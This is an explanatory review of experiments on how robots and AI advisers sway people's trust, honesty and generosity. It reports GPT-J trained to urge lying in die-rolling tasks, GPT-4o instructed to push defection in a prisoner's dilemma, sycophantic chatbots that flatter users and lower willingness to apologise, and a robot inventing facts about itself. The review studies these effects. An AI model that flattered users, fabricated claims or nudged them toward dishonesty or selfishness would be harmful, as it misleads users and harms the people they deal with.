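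These results don't contradict the earlier findings on algorithm aversion, because iCub's advice was never wrong. Even when noise replaced a spoken clue, the correct text appeared on the screen. The researchers deliberately avoided wrong hints, since players might have mistaken them for difficult ones. The study therefore shows that people forgive a robot for a stutter or a crash, but it didn't test how they would respond if the robot sent them to the wrong chair.

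In the first study, the 21 people who gambled and lost liked iCub more and trusted its ability more after the game than before, so they didn't seem to see the loss as a failure of its advice. Aroyo suggests that they felt sympathy for a childlike robot that might be sad about the loss. A simpler explanation is that the sixth egg really was in the room, so players who didn't find it could blame themselves.

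People may follow a robot even when they suspect it is faulty. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examined what people do when a family healthcare robot contradicts someone's memory. Participants were more likely to go with the robot, and their most common explanation was that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. Many who suspected a malfunction or third-party interference were still likely to follow the robot's recommendation. This happened whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency.

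### Facts, judgement and politeness

The near-total obedience to iCub's pointing doesn't extend to every kind of question. Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015), in *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, sat 56 adults in front of the same type of robot and asked them questions with two possible answers. Some were about facts, such as which of two bottles was heavier or which of two sounds was higher. Others required social judgement, such as whether a swimming cap or flip-flops mattered more at the pool. The participant answered first, then iCub answered, and she could keep or change her answer. A hidden operator made iCub disagree with her on everything except factual questions with an obvious answer.

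On average, people switched to iCub's answer in 32% of disagreements about facts and 20% of those about social matters. Almost half never switched on a social question. The experiment had no control group that got a second chance to answer without hearing from the robot, so some of the switching may have nothing to do with iCub. That problem affects both kinds of question, and the difference between them suggests that people trust a robot more to measure things than to judge social matters.

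Two differences may explain why people followed iCub much less here than in the treasure hunt. The hunters could check a hint at once, while the people at the table had no way to find out who was right on most of the hard questions. The hunters also had no idea where the eggs were, whereas the people at the table had already stated an opinion aloud. The previous section described a similar contrast between experiments that make people write down an estimate first and those that let them go straight to a chatbot.

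Whether to gamble €7.50 is more a matter of judgement than of fact. If people who trust a robot's facts don't also trust its judgement, iCub's correct hints should have done little to make its suggestion persuasive. Gaudiello and colleagues looked for a link between the two kinds of trust, but only three people followed iCub on at least half the social questions, which was too few to test for one. Two of those three had mostly ignored it on the factual questions.

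People may comply with robots partly out of politeness. When one person takes another's opinion into account, the other tends to do the same in return. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, tested whether this also happens with a robot. People judged the distance between two dots that flashed on a tablet, saw a partner's estimate, and could then revise their own. The researchers told some of them that the partner was iCub, a robot they had met beforehand, and others that it was a computer. In fact, the same algorithm produced the estimates for both groups.

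Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.35 when it came from iCub and 0.26 when it came from the computer. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it fits Lu and colleagues' finding that people favour AI more when it has a body. Both figures were too low, because the partner was more accurate than every participant. Yet participants rated themselves slightly more accurate than their partner.

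In the next part, the person and the partner took turns making the final decision. The partner moved a long way toward the person's estimates in one version and hardly moved in the other. People thought less of a partner that gave way to them. With iCub, their own estimates also became less accurate. Yet they gave the compliant robot's advice as much weight as before. Zonca and colleagues suggest that they didn't want to snub a partner that had taken their estimates into account.

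Before the last block, participants learned that iCub would have no more turns after theirs. They then gave its advice about 0.03 less weight, which is consistent with having followed it earlier to stay on good terms with the robot. The drop for the computer was smaller and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two drops wasn't significant either, so the politeness explanation is plausible but unproven. Participants showed no sign of full human-style reciprocity, in which they would have followed the compliant robot more than the stubborn one.

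People can also comply with a robot while disagreeing with it, so following a robot is not the same as trusting it. In another of Aroyo's experiments, an android copy of a well-known Japanese professor made socially inappropriate requests. Most participants recognised that the requests were wrong but eventually did as the android asked. These requests were instructions rather than hints.

### Gifts and favours that backfire

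If people treated robots as they treat each other, a robot could gain influence by doing them a favour. In *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?* (Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues, 2016), 60 people played 20 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against Nao, a small humanoid robot, for 50 cents a win. With half of them, Nao cheated every few rounds by changing its gesture after seeing theirs so that they won. This increased their earnings by 20–25%.

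Nao then asked for help with an extra task, describing icons to it from a pile of 150. The researchers had made the task boring on purpose, and people could stop whenever they liked. Agreeing to this unpaid work was a small choice in the robot's favor, and 57 of the 60 people agreed. But those who had received the extra money described only 5.5 icons on average, compared with 10.1 for those who had played against an honest robot.

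Nao's wording also seems to have mattered. With some players it hinted, saying "Enjoy the extra money" during the game and later that friends help friends. These players described about seven icons whether or not Nao had cheated for them. Nao told the others outright, "I need your help later". They described 13 icons if Nao had played honestly and fewer than four if it had let them win. So letting players win reduced the number of icons they described only when Nao also made it fairly plain that it wanted something in return. Each average comes from about 15 people, which makes the pattern suggestive at best.

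Players liked the bribing robot slightly more than the honest one, even though they did less for it. Sandoval and colleagues found little moral disapproval, so resentment of the bribe may not explain why players did less. Of the 30 people who got the extra wins, three reported odd behaviour to the experimenter and called it a malfunction. In a written questionnaire, 11 mentioned that Nao had let them win, which some found confusing and others thought was kind. A robot that breaks the rules of a simple game may look broken, and people may not want to spend much time helping it.

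Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, looked more directly at what people suspect. Either a man in his twenties or a Nao robot offered people a cookie, saying it was left over from a meal with friends. Half the offers included $2 for eating it. The researchers presented the offer to 466 Americans online as an imagined scenario with a photograph, and to 224 people on a New Zealand campus who didn't know they were in a study. The table gives the share who accepted, calculated from the published regression.

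| Who made the offer | Cookie | Cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, online | 26% | 12% |
| Robot, online | 53% | 40% |
| Man, in person | 65% | 24% |
| Robot, in person | 61% | 30% |

Adding money made the offer less attractive in every case. On campus, it halved acceptance of the robot's cookie. Lebrun and colleagues explain this with "phantom costs": when someone is generous for no apparent reason, people imagine a hidden drawback, such as a poisoned cookie. On a scale from 1 to 7, online participants rated how much they agreed that the robot had hidden reasons. The average rose from 2.8 for the cookie alone to 4.0 with the money. For the man, it rose from 3.3 to 5.1, so people were suspicious of the robot too, but less than of the man.

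The campus figures include only people who stopped to respond to the offer. Another 388 people noticed the robot and walked on, while only 17 did so with the man. Counting them as refusals would reduce the robot's overall acceptance rate from 45% to about 10%, and the man's from 44% to 38%. The robot therefore appeared to do as well as the man in person only among the minority who were willing to talk to it.

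Some of the treasure hunters held the opposite view of robots' motives. Five said they had answered iCub's personal questions more openly because a machine can't have ulterior motives, and another reasoned that "someone ethical programmed it". The cookie experiment shows how people can lose this confidence once a robot does something that needs explaining. Hints and a bonus round in a treasure hunt need no explanation, because people expect a robot in a game to offer them. This may be the main advantage of accurate hints over gifts as a way to gain influence. If so, the influence is also fragile, because a request that doesn't fit the robot's role, such as a sudden question about a player's savings, could make people wonder about its motives.

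### Robots that run on language models

The robots described so far recited scripts. A robot that runs on a language model can answer questions and adapt what it says to the person, which could make it more persuasive. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of research on such robots, concludes that language models often worsen overtrust and overreliance. Human-like cues lead people to expect more of a robot than it can reliably do, and the model still makes things up and reasons inconsistently.

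There is less evidence on whether these robots change people's decisions. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (Vonschallen and Finsler, 2025) reports a pilot experiment that varied the robot's appearance and the information it had about itself. Participants responded well to expressive gestures and to polite suggestions backed by reasons. They also complained of slow replies and wanted arguments that fitted their situation. The pilot tested whether the method works, so it suggests what might make a robot persuasive but doesn't measure how persuasive it is.

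In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a robot made small talk while it worked with people on a task, and some of them felt obliged to answer. The robot also invented facts about itself. When one participant asked if it was the robot she saw when she walked past a certain archway, it said, "Yes, that's likely me". If politeness makes people follow robots, as Zonca and colleagues suspect, a robot that can chat about anything has more opportunities to influence them this way.

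*When May I Help You?* (2026) updates the treasure hunt's format by having a language-model robot pass hints to two people trying to get out of an escape room. In one version, the robot speaks only to deliver a hint or when someone says its name. In the other, it responds to everything it hears, and after 90 seconds without interaction it asks the players how they are getting on and whether it can help. This allows a comparison between a robot that waits and one that volunteers help, whereas iCub's players had to ask for most of their hints.

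In the escape room, a scheduling program or, in exceptional cases, an experimenter supplies the hints, and the language model passes them on in conversation. An operator could use the same method to give a robot hints that promote a particular choice, and the players would hear them from the helper that had been giving them good hints.

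## AI advice to lie for money

A player in the treasure hunt who took iCub's last suggestion risked her own €7.50, but a person who follows advice to lie for money gains at someone else's expense. Researchers often study this kind of lie with die-rolling tasks, which give everyone the same small temptation to lie and make it impossible to catch any individual liar.

### Measuring lies that nobody can see

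In the die-rolling task, a person rolls a die in private and is paid according to the number she reports. Leib and colleagues used the task, which comes from a 2013 paper by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, to test AI advice. They paid 50p per point, so someone who rolled a two and reported a six got an extra £2, and the researchers couldn't know she had lied.

The researchers could still detect lying in a group by comparing its reports with what a fair die produces, which is an average of 3.5 and a six 16.7% of the time. If 200 people report an average of 4.2, some of them have almost certainly lied, though nobody can tell which ones.

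The share of sixes also gives a rough estimate of how many people lied as much as they could:

implied share lying up to a six = (share of sixes − 1/6) / (5/6)

Out of 100 people, about 17 roll a six and 83 roll something lower. If 21 report a six, about four of those 83 must have lied, or about 5%. The formula works only if people actually roll a fair die and nobody who rolls a six reports a lower number. It also misses smaller lies, such as reporting a five after rolling a two, perhaps because a five looks less suspicious.

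The stakes were low, because participants knew that only a random tenth of them would receive the money they claimed. Even reporting a one as a six was worth only 25p on average. But people who lie about dice also seem to cheat elsewhere. Leib and colleagues cite studies that link lying in this task to riding public transport without paying and to missing work without a reason.

### The experiment with GPT-J

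The researchers first hired 367 people online to write advice, randomly assigning them to argue for either honesty or lying. Those arguing for honesty could earn £3 if a reader reported her true die roll, and those arguing for lying could earn £3 if a reader reported a six. To work out these bonuses, the researchers had four readers roll a die on a computer screen, where the researchers could see the result.

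They then trained GPT-J, a now-obsolete open-source language model with six billion parameters, on the two sets of texts separately and had it generate new advice of each kind. Two coders checked samples of the human and AI texts for coherence and clear advice. Of GPT-J's texts, 79% passed, compared with 57% of the human texts for honesty and 65% of those for lying. The researchers used 20 human and 20 AI texts for each type of advice, 80 in all. GPT-J's advice to lie included the argument that the task is just a game, so "there's no harm in being a little bit dishonest".

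Another 1,817 people did the die-rolling task, in nine groups of about 200. One group, the control, got no advice. The other eight got advice to lie or to be honest, written by a person or by GPT-J, with the source disclosed or not, in every combination. The table shows the control group and the four groups that were not told the source. The last column applies the formula above to the published shares of sixes.

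| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six | Implied share lying up to a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 20.7% | 5% |
| To lie, from GPT-J | 4.60 | 32.4% | 19% |
| To lie, from a person | 4.59 | 38.9% | 27% |
| To be honest, from GPT-J | 4.01 | 21.9% | 6% |
| To be honest, from a person | 3.93 | 19.3% | 3% |

People lied somewhat even without advice. GPT-J's advice to lie raised the average report by 0.61 points (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.89), worth about 30p. The implied share who falsely reported a six rose from 5% to 19%. Each share comes from only about 200 people, so the first could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 11%, and the second from 12% to 26%.

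Many people who lied reported a number below six. In the control group, about 4% of people reported a six they hadn't rolled. Even if all of them had rolled a one, they would have raised the average by only 0.2 points, but the average was 0.49 points higher than honest reports would have produced. Most of the excess must therefore have come from people who exaggerated their roll without claiming a six. Leib and colleagues also found that the full distribution of reports, not just the average, differed between people who read GPT-J's advice to lie and people who read nothing.

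Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reran the published analysis on the original data and got the same main results, which also held when they changed the statistical methods. This rules out some kinds of error, but without a new experiment it can't show whether other people would react the same way.

### Human or machine, disclosed or not

GPT-J's advice raised reports by almost exactly as much as a person's advice did, whereas algorithm aversion would have made its effect weaker. The true difference could still be nearly 0.3 points in either direction, which is about half the effect of the advice. People reported more sixes after human advice (38.9%) than after GPT-J's (32.4%), though chance could explain this gap.

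A Bayesian analysis in Leib and colleagues' appendix gives better evidence that the source of the advice didn't matter. The data were at least ten times more likely under a model that includes only the direction of the advice than under any model that also includes its source or whether that source was disclosed.

Participants who weren't told whether a person or GPT-J had written the advice could hardly react to its source, because they couldn't tell what it was. The researchers offered some of them a chance of a £1 bonus for identifying the source, and 401 of 803 guessed correctly, about what random guessing would produce. They guessed "AI" about 57% of the time for both sources.

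Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not reduce lying in this experiment. After GPT-J's advice to lie, the average report was 4.62 among those who knew that an AI had written the advice and 4.60 among those who didn't.

There are two reasons not to generalise too far from this result. First, participants who weren't told the source knew there was a 50% chance that an AI had written the advice, so the study compared knowing with suspecting. A shopper who has no idea that she is talking to a machine might react more strongly to finding out. Second, the disclosure explained that the algorithm had learned from other participants' advice. Readers could reasonably have treated its text as a summary of human opinion, which would make it less surprising that they followed it as they would follow a person's advice.

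### What happens when the advisor shares the gain

The writers who argued for lying earned money only if their reader reported a six, which was also the report that earned the reader the most. The readers didn't know the writers stood to gain, so they can't have lied as a favour to them.

The £3 bonus could have distorted the advice, because those writers had no reason to recommend reporting a four or a five. Leib and colleagues therefore ran four more groups, with 793 participants. Each of the 207 writers for these groups earned what their reader earned and could choose whether to argue for honesty or for lying. The researchers again trained GPT-J on this advice.

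Sixteen of the 20 selected human texts recommended lying, as did 11 of the 20 from GPT-J. Average reports in the four groups ranged from 4.26 to 4.57, all higher than in the control group. The difference was not quite statistically significant for GPT-J's advice without disclosure (p = 0.066).

These groups provide a check on the main result. If texts recommending honesty have no effect and those recommending lying raise the average report by 0.6, a set of GPT-J texts in which 55% recommend lying should raise it by 0.33, and a set of human texts in which 80% do should raise it by 0.48. The actual increases, averaged over the two groups in each case, were 0.42 and 0.54, which is about as close as one could expect with groups of this size.

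The extra groups also show how corrupt advice can arise without anyone asking for it. The researchers only tied the writers' pay to the readers' pay, and most of the selected writers recommended lying. GPT-J imitated their texts and so repeated some of this advice. A company that trains a sales assistant on the habits of its highest-earning staff could get a similar result.

### Why advice to be honest had no measurable effect

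Honest advice could not have changed the average as much as advice to lie. Without advice, the average was only 0.49 points above the honest value, so perfect honesty would have lowered it by no more than that, while advice to lie could have raised it by two points.

The experiment also can't rule out a modest benefit from honest advice. Combined, the four groups that received honest advice reported an average of 0.02 points less than the control group. Based on the published regression, the data are still compatible with a reduction of about 0.24 points, or about half of the overreporting.

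Some of the honest texts were also poor. One, generated by GPT-J, included an instruction to make sure that both dice showed the same number, although there was only one die. A human writer asked for the truth but pointed out that the researchers would accept any number and that there was no penalty for a wrong one. Others tried to scare readers by claiming that the computer knew what they had rolled, which people rolling a die at home had little reason to believe.

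Still, overreliance should have made people follow the honest advice as readily as the advice to lie. The lopsided result fits better with the idea that people use advice when it lets them do what they already want to do.

### Norms, excuses and shared blame

Leib and colleagues considered three ways advice could make lying easier. It could change what people believe others do or approve of, give them a justification, or let them share responsibility with the advisor. After the task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate, common and justifiable it was to report a higher number than the one rolled. The table gives the average ratings of people who didn't know the source of the advice.

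| Reporting a higher number is... | No advice | GPT-J's advice to be honest | GPT-J's advice to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 25 | 22 | 34 |
| Common | 66 | 63 | 75 |
| Justifiable | 29 | 29 | 41 |

The ratings closely match the behaviour. Advice to lie raised all three ratings, while advice to be honest did not significantly change any of them. Among people who knew the source, the ratings also depended on the direction of the advice but not on whether it came from an AI. This is evidence against both theories in which one source is a better indication of a social norm than the other.

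However, these are only correlations between participants' ratings and their behavior, and participants gave the ratings after reporting their roll. The advice may have persuaded them that lying was common and excusable, and they lied as a result. Or they may have lied because of the advice and then adjusted their opinions to feel better about it. Leib and colleagues say they can't tell which happened.

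Their regressions don't settle it either. Controlling for the ratings shrinks the gap between GPT-J's two kinds of advice by a third, from 0.59 to 0.40 points, but both explanations predict this. A better test would change people's beliefs directly, for instance by telling some of them, without recommending anything, how many earlier participants had lied.

There is less support for shared responsibility. On a scale where 0 meant that the participant was fully responsible and 100 that the advisor was, the average was about 28 with an AI and 27 with a person. People therefore shared a little of the blame with either advisor but kept most of it. They didn't assign significantly more of it to an advisor who had recommended lying than to one who had recommended honesty, and those who assigned more didn't report higher rolls. (Whether other people blame the liar less is a separate question, which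 *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) examines.)

People who read advice to lie reported feeling slightly guiltier than people without advice (11 compared with 8 out of 100), although the difference was just short of statistical significance. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that the advice gave people an excuse and so made them feel less guilty. But they had also lied more, so the advice could still have eased the guilt that each lie caused. It is harder to explain why people who read advice to be honest reported only half as much guilt as people without advice, even though they lied about as much.

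Leib and colleagues' design doesn't rule out two other explanations. Many of the texts encouraging lying mentioned that nobody could see the roll, so some readers may have learned that lying was safe. The researchers also introduced each text with the words "To help you with your decision", so a participant advised to report a six could have concluded that they didn't mind if she lied. The coins experiment with ChatGPT had the same problem. An employee who gets corrupt advice from her company's own software could similarly conclude that her boss doesn't mind if she follows it.

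### From GPT-2 to current chatbots

The effect of AI advice on lying doesn't depend on a particularly capable model. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) had already reported it with GPT-2, an even weaker model than GPT-J. The experiment's 1,572 participants did a two-player version of the task. The first player rolled and reported a number, and the second saw that report before doing the same. They earned money only if their reported numbers matched, and higher matching numbers paid more.

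Only the first players got advice. Their average report was 4.22 without advice, 4.22 after GPT-2's advice to be honest and 4.99 after its advice to lie. The pattern was the same as with GPT-J, and again disclosing the source had no significant effect. But lying also improved the partner's chance of a large payment, so some first players may have lied partly out of generosity. The larger effect therefore doesn't mean GPT-2 was more persuasive than GPT-J.

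Current models write far better than GPT-J. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later DeepSeek v3, with people who earned a bonus if they persuaded a quiz taker to choose a particular answer, which could be right or wrong. If newer models can beat paid persuaders, the finding that GPT-J and human writers tied may not hold for them. But persuading someone that a wrong answer is right is different from persuading them to lie, because the quiz takers wanted the right answer and lost money by following bad advice.

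GPT-J's readers also got a single short text and couldn't reply. Maier and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments on AI advice and incentivised choices tested this kind of one-way advice. In a conversation, a chatbot learns what the user wants to do and can supply reasons for doing it. According to Maier and colleagues, people can justify selfish choices by staying vague about the consequences or by picking whichever definition of fairness suits them.

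Their own donation experiment showed no clear sign that a chatbot makes people more selfish in this way, even though ChatGPT-5.5 wrote about 525 words per conversation, eight times as much as the human advisors. The design may have weakened the advice's effect, because people with an advisor had to state a provisional donation before the chat, and that amount strongly predicted their final donation. The control group stated only a final donation.

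This result is consistent with the one from the die-rolling task, because the researchers trained GPT-J on texts that argued for lying but told ChatGPT only to discuss the donation and stay on topic. An AI advisor that isn't told to push people in one direction may have little effect on average, even if the same model could corrupt them when an operator wants it to.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much broader experiment on whether agreeable chatbots push people further in the direction they already favour. Each of 1,510 Americans faced ten decisions from a set of 30. In one of the 30, the participant knew a number that another person had to guess, and could either reveal or hide it. The participant earned more if the guess was high, while the other person earned more if it was accurate.

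For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or chatted with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for a few minutes. The chatbots were sycophantic: they tended to flatter users and agree with them. They were 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it.

Even so, the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by an average of 0.22 standard deviations across the 30 decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite. The effect was not significantly different for decisions with a moral side. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be even more agreeable, the effect shrank, but the chats still didn't push people further apart.

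Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery, discount it and still pick up useful information. In decisions with a correct answer, the chats made people more accurate. This eases one worry, that a chatbot could turn a slight temptation to cheat into a firm plan. But the gap between would-be cheats and honest people can narrow because the would-be cheats become more honest, the honest people become less so, or both. The narrowing alone therefore doesn't show whether a chatbot makes people more honest overall.

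Hiding a number is also milder than reporting a false one, and neither experiment had a chatbot argue for dishonesty. The closest test of current chatbots would repeat the die-rolling task with a live conversation, in which the model is instructed to advise some people to lie and others to be honest, and to make no recommendation to the rest. People can also have the AI lie for them, and Scientific American reports that machines complied with instructions to cheat far more readily than humans did.

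### Robots that promote honesty

GPT-J's written appeals to honesty didn't work, but a robot's spoken ones might. *Robots as Moral Advisors* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 199 US participants, who watched videos of Nao, the small humanoid robot from the bribery experiment. Participants rolled a virtual die on an outside website and reported the number. They earned 10 cents for reporting a one, 30 for a two, 50 for a three, 70 for a four, 90 for a five and nothing for a six.

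Nao told everyone that they shared a pool of 90 cents with the next participant, so cheating would leave less for that person. One group heard nothing more. The other three each heard one more sentence, based on a different ethical theory. Nao told one group that cheating is morally wrong, another that cheating "will make you a cheater", and the third that a good member of the community wouldn't cheat at other members' expense.

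A five was the best number to report, so the formula for sixes works here with fives.

| Nao's additional sentence | Reported a five | Implied share lying up to a five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 51 (35%) | 22% |
| Cheating is morally wrong | 20 of 53 (38%) | 25% |
| Cheating will make you a cheater | 23 of 48 (48%) | 38% |
| A good community member wouldn't cheat | 20 of 47 (43%) | 31% |

Participants in all four groups clearly lied. Only 12 of the 199 reported the worthless six, when a fair die should have produced about 33. None of the three moral sentences made a statistically significant difference, and cheating was, if anything, more common with them. Compared with the first group, the pooled results of the other three are consistent with anything from an 8-percentage-point drop in reported fives to a 23-point rise, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

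The first group wasn't a true no-advice control, because Nao had already warned everyone about the harm to the next participant. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding one more sentence to the warning, not the effect of the warning itself. It is still striking that so many people cheated after hearing that this would harm another participant. In the GPT-J experiments, by contrast, the loss fell on a research budget.

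In earlier research without robots, messages against being a cheater prevented more dishonesty than messages against cheating. When Nao gave the message against being a cheater, it had the worst result of the three. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may resent hearing this from a robot, but chance could explain the difference, and the study had no human advisor for comparison. They also wonder whether people would take a robot more seriously in person than in a short video.

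Some evidence suggests that physical presence matters. In *Robot Presence and Human Honesty*, Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues (2015) had people do a task alone, with a person in the room or with a robot in the room. The robot was a moving head with eyes on a tablet screen. It looked around at random and regularly turned toward the participant, but it couldn't see their answers and gave no moral advice.

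Participants saw a square for 1.25 seconds and then said which half contained more dots. In the first 42 rounds, they earned 10 cents for a correct answer and one cent for a wrong one. In the next 42, they earned 10 cents for choosing the right side and one cent for choosing the left, regardless of which side had more dots, although they were still asked to be accurate. In the last 42, the left side paid more. If the dots favoured each side equally often, someone who answered accurately would earn $2.31 in each of the last two blocks, while someone who always chose the better-paid side would earn $4.20.

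Comparing the blocks helped the researchers tell lies from honest mistakes. Someone who can't count the dots fast enough should make errors in both directions, while a liar's errors should favor whichever answer pays more.

People cheated in all three conditions, but a robot in the room reduced cheating as much as a person did. Hoffman and colleagues had expected the robot to reduce cheating, but less than a person would. A robot's mere presence therefore seems to have encouraged honesty more than Nao's arguments did, although the two experiments used different tasks and only one put the robot in the same room as the participants.

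However, people who cheated in front of the robot felt significantly less guilty than those who cheated in front of a person. People may have behaved better around the robot because they felt watched, without worrying much about being judged. If so, the effect could wear off once they realise it can't see their answers.

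## AI advice to favour oneself over others, and who is blamed

In most of the die-rolling experiments, people who lied took money only from a research budget. In sharing games, people who keep money leave less for another player or a charity, and they can do so without lying. Economists use these games to measure how much people will give up for others. Several experiments have added AI advice to the games, but the AI argued for selfishness in only a few.

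### Human and AI advice in three sharing games

In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has to accept the split. In a public goods game, players pay into a common fund, which grows and is then split equally, so a contribution helps the group but costs the contributor. In a stag hunt, both players do best if both choose a risky option, but a player who chooses it alone gets nothing. A safe option pays a smaller amount whatever the other player does.

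*Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) compared human and AI advice in all three games, using participants recruited online. A 2024 appendix to the paper gives the rules. The dictator had 100 tokens to divide, each worth one cent. In the public goods game, two players had 100 tokens each, and payments into a shared fund grew by 50%. Each token paid in returned 0.75 tokens to each player, so the contributor lost a quarter of a token overall. In the stag hunt, the risky option paid 100 tokens each if both players chose it, and the safe one paid 50. One of the three games, picked at random, determined a player's bonus.

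A first group of players wrote the human advice, at least three sentences for each game, and a chatbot wrote the AI advice. Both kinds made later players more prosocial (willing to act for others' benefit), but human advice had a larger effect. It raised the probability of choosing the risky option in the stag hunt by 14%, contributions to the fund by 19% and gifts in the dictator game by 8%. Players also preferred human advice and were more willing to pay for it.

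The three results aren't equally good evidence of generosity. If a player in the stag hunt thinks her partner will choose the risky option with probability p, that option earns her 100p tokens on average, compared with a certain 50 from the safe one. A completely selfish player should therefore choose the risky option whenever p is above one half, so advice could increase cooperation just by making people more optimistic about their partners. This could happen in the public goods game too, because many people contribute only if they expect others to. In the dictator game the partner makes no decision, so optimism can't explain the increase, which was only 8%.

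It also isn't clear that people gave more weight to human advice because it was human. According to Babin and Chauhan, the human texts were more specific and intuitive and appealed more to social norms, while the chatbot's explained risk and strategy. Advice to share because it is the decent thing to do may produce more sharing than advice about strategy, whoever wrote it. In at least one version of the experiment, players also chose which kind of advice to read, and those who chose another player's advice may have been more cooperative to begin with.

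A cleaner test would give randomly chosen readers the same text under different labels, as Logg and colleagues did with numerical estimates. An experiment on quarrels, described below, did this and found that the label made no difference to people's judgements. The content of the advice is therefore the more likely explanation here too, although quarrels and sharing games may work differently.

### A chatbot with instructions to promote selfishness

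Both of Babin and Chauhan's advisors made people more cooperative. In *AI Advice and Cooperation*, Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024) tested whether a chatbot could make people less cooperative. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Two cooperators got 5 points each and two defectors got 2 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1.

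Each point was worth 10p, so a player who defected against a cooperator earned an extra 20p and cost her partner 40p, which makes defecting a clear user-serving choice.

Before deciding, some of the 500 participants had four minutes to chat with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to promote either cooperation or defection. All of these participants knew that their partner could use the same chatbot, but only some knew which option it would promote. Another group decided without a chatbot. The table shows the share who cooperated, calculated from the published regression.

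| Chatbot's instructions | Players didn't know them | Players knew them |
|---|---|---|
| Promote cooperation | 79% | 90% |
| Promote defection | 54% | 26% |
| No chatbot | 79% | – |

The chatbot that promoted defection reduced cooperation by 25 percentage points among players who didn't know its instructions. The effect is large given that many of these players never got the advice. About three quarters of players with a chatbot asked it about the game, and in the defection groups it recommended defection to 81% of those who asked, so only about 60% of players in those groups got that advice.

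The chatbot that promoted cooperation had no effect on players who didn't know its instructions. As with advice about die rolls, only the selfish advice worked. But 79% of people cooperated without a chatbot, compared with about 51% in an earlier study with the same payoffs, so cooperation had much more room to fall than to rise.

Players who knew the chatbot's instructions followed its advice more than those who did not, although Aharon and colleagues had predicted that they would ignore it. This is probably because they also knew what the chatbot was telling their partner. A player who knows that a chatbot is urging her partner to defect may defect to protect herself. Consistent with this, players' expectations about their partners shifted in the direction the chatbot promoted, and players tended to say that they would cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector.

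This disclosure was therefore quite different from telling a shopper that a shop's chatbot promotes certain brands of dog food. The best brand for her doesn't depend on what the chatbot tells other customers.

The selfish advice also had the advantage of being roughly true. The chatbot told one player that defection typically pays off whatever the scenario, which is correct in a prisoner's dilemma played once. When promoting cooperation, it falsely told another player that this option "ensures they maximize their potential earnings".

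The experiment shows that a chatbot can make people less cooperative, but not how much of the change came from greed rather than fear of a selfish partner. A dictator game in which a chatbot argues for keeping the money would separate the two, because the recipient makes no decision. The charity in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues had no decision to make either, but the chatbot didn't argue for either side.

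### Flattery after a quarrel

A chatbot can encourage selfishness without recommending it. Suppose a woman left a friend out of a dinner and asks a chatbot whether that was wrong. If the chatbot replies that she was only looking after herself, she may see less reason to apologise, which leaves the friend worse off.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writer the forum's members had judged to be in the wrong. The 11 models they tested still affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

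Those models are now old, but newer ones are still sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their decision experiment to 102 more models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they talked live with a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own, and the chatbot either took their side or didn't. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic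 AI.

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with a human or AI label | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, where people knew the whole story and had probably already made up their minds. The drop there was 0.49 points, or about 10%, compared with 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts.

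The second experiment labelled the same AI-written replies as coming from either a human or an AI. People trusted the "human" more and thought its replies were better. But as with GPT-J's advice to lie, disclosing that the replies came from an AI did not significantly reduce their influence on people's judgements.

One possible reason for sycophancy's effect is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The user may not have been thinking about her friend when she decided whether she owed an apology.

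### Intentions, apologies and real choices

Cheng and colleagues measured how willing participants were to make amends, not whether they made them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the statements that participants rated, including "I should apologize for what happened". Someone can agree with that statement and never apologise, or disagree and apologise anyway to keep the peace.

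Participants in the imagined conflicts wrote a message to the friend involved, which was the closest measure of behaviour. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. This is a big difference, but the friend was imaginary and apologising had no real consequences.

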